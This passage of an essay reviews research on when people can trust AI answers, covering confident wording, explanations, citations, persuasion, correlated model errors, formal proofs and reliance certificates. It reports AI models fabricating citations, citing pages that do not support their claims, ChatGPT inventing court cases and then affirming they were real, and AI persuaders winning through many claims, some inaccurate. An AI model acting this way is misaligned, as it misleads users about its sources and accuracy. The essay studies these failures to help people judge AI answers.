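Confident wording can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Yet in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system advising them was highly certain. They were also more confident when its advice was correct, but by much less.

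Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. They tended to overestimate it, but their estimates improved when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's internal probability. The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5, but the result suggests that readers can use information about a model's confidence when the wording conveys it accurately.

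Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
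|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Only the sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but more than two-thirds of people still accepted the wrong answers.

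Contradictions in the explanations did help people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave population figures that came to about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. So it is worth checking an explanation for contradictions, though most of the explanations for wrong answers had none.

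### What a citation adds

A citation can help by giving people a way to check an answer, but 189 of the 308 participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, and the sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

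Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Making the evidence easier to see may help people judge an answer's accuracy. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the steps of a data analysis. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did without any explanation.

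The pages that language models cite often don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations, then used another model to compare each claim with its source. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with the other leading models in between. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%.

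These rates may be too harsh, because the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports different results from other tests. One test found support for 78% to 94% of cited claims, while in another the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The paper also found that 3–13% of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated.

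A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it, but then the reader has only the model's word for it. A made-up source is easy to expose, but a real one can be harder to check. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an evaluation of three legal research tools that gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that didn't support the point, which a lawyer can discover only by reading and understanding the case. So the woman should give little weight to a link to a drug reference unless she opens it and finds both medicines on the page.

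### Persuasion

An answer might also convince her just by containing a lot of information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

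The advantage seems to have come mostly from making more claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

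Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

A person who feels convinced after a long, detailed answer has learned very little about whether it is true. These findings are correlations, and the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, which a pharmacy chain's assistant is not supposed to do. Persuasiveness is also not a sign of falsehood, since some of the AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders.

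### When several models agree

The woman could ask a second assistant the same question. Suppose each is right 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions like hers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.64% of the time, and an answer they agreed on would be right more than 99% of the time. That would be enough for her to take both medicines tonight.

Unfortunately, models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, two assistants that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong

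0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

of the time, over seven times as often as independent ones. They are both right about 88.8% of the time, so an answer they agree on has an 88.8/(88.8 + 4.8), or 95%, chance of being right. The second assistant has raised her confidence from 92% to 95%, well short of the 98.9% she needs.

Hossain and colleagues summarise the loss by estimating how many independent judges would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

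effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Those three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, count as about 3.5.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on factual questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but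 a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that a vote across models works better when their wrong answers differ, because the right answer is then the one they have in common. But it also describes a "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect these errors.

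Asking a different kind of source may be more useful than asking another equally good one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. If the woman's second assistant were right just 66% of the time but had that low correlation with the first, their agreement would still raise her confidence to about 94%. A drug reference that pharmacists maintain should be both more accurate than the second assistant and less likely to share the first one's errors. Disagreement is also useful and easy to look for. If two equally good assistants contradict each other, she has no reason to act on either answer until she has checked.

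### Answers that carry their own check

If a model reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers instead of trusting the model. Computers now make the same kind of check possible for some very long arguments. Lean, for example, is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps.

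In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic relative of whether P equals NP. It concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is like the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large grids are easy to compute, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

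Someone who accepts such a proof has to trust the checker instead of the model. The checker's core could contain a bug, but it is small, many people have examined it, and others can run a separately written checker on the same proof. She should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and Lean can list the axioms it uses.

She also has to trust that the formal statement says what people take it to say. Lean would also accept a proof about badly chosen definitions. If someone defined "easy to compute" so narrowly that hardly anything qualified, proving that permanents are hard would be simple but worthless. The number system matters too, because in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. A layperson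 still relies on testimony, but from an expert about a few definitions rather than from a model about a whole proof.

Few everyday answers can be checked this way. Lean could confirm that a dose follows from a formula, but not that the formula is right for this woman's kidneys. Nobody has axioms that would prove an answer like "These two medicines are safe together."

### A certificate for a single recommendation

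Researchers have proposed other ways to show when people may rely on a model. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, designed a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options where no one can look up the right answer. By "warrant" they mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support, which is narrower than the usual philosophical sense. Their example is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The certificate has four tiers of tests:

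- Tier 0 repeats the question in the same words.
- Tier 1 changes the wording but not the decision, for instance by reversing the order of the options or asking which is *worse*.
- Tier 2 narrows the question, perhaps to engineering students.
- Tier 3 widens it or moves it to a neighbouring case, such as high-school students.

A recommendation fails a tier if it changes even once. A recommendation that fails Tier 0 or 1 gets "No Warrant". One that first fails at Tier 2 gets "Conditional Warrant", one that fails only Tier 3 gets "Basic Warrant", and one that passes every tier gets "Strong Warrant".

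Vardi and Sedoc tried this with seven models on 100 everyday choices. For six of the models, recommendations with higher grades were significantly more likely to concern choices on which people agreed with one another. The certificate also caught some false confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether an artist should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, but changed their recommendation when the test repeated or reworded the question.

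Human agreement is a weak substitute for truth, since people can agree on a mistake. In a more encouraging second test, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions and decided in advance which grade each deserved. The grades on the models' certificates matched the experts' grades exactly only 30% to 60% of the time, but where the experts had named a better option, every recommendation graded above "No Warrant" was for that option.

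The woman could borrow the method. She could ask her question several times, then ask whether she should *avoid* the combination, then ask about people over 70 or with kidney disease. If the answer changed for kidney disease, she would know to find out whether she has it. But a model that had learned an outdated fact could repeat it through all four tiers and earn "Strong Warrant". The certificate also depends on the user to decide which variations are reasonable, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that testing too few can make the grade too high but never too low.

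### Conditions for systems and institutions

Karnatak and colleagues start from two qualities that many philosophers look for in a trustworthy speaker, competence and responsiveness to the audience, which resemble the āpta's knowledge and goodwill. They assume the system is accurate and derive three further conditions for warranted reliance, each of them necessary. The system must communicate the limits of its competence ("epistemic humility"), let users inspect and challenge its answers ("epistemic access"), and treat users as people whose own knowledge and needs count ("resistance to epistemic injustice").

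Karnatak and colleagues have not tested the framework as a measuring instrument, but they use it to diagnose known failures. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two American lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that they were. Karnatak and colleagues count this as a second failure of humility, which a test of first answers would have missed. They also discuss a medical test in which models gave fuller guidance to someone who wrote as a doctor than to a patient with the same problem. The woman might likewise get a worse answer because she wrote as a patient.

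The three conditions are probably not all necessary in every case. A boastful model lacks humility, but if it produces a Lean proof, its readers have excellent grounds to accept the theorem. Karnatak and colleagues let the required level of each condition vary with the context, so they could require very little humility here, but then calling it necessary doesn't mean much. The framework works better as a list of things to look for in a system, though it sets no thresholds and users still have to inspect the system themselves.

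In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) consider future systems that pursue knowledge on their own and change what everyone else reads. They want such systems to demonstrate competence in each field, behave truthfully and humbly, and make their claims falsifiable. A falsifiable claim would come with its evidence and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. An assistant could already do some of this, for example by telling the woman that its answer assumes healthy kidneys and no third medicine.

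They also propose signed records showing which system produced a claim and from what sources, and "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted material that libraries and universities would maintain. The proposal is a roadmap without experiments, and a signature would not show that a claim is true. But Marchal and colleagues warn that AI agents will produce many sources that look independent but repeat one another, and signed records could address that danger. If the woman could see that three websites had copied the same model's answer, she would know to count them as one source.
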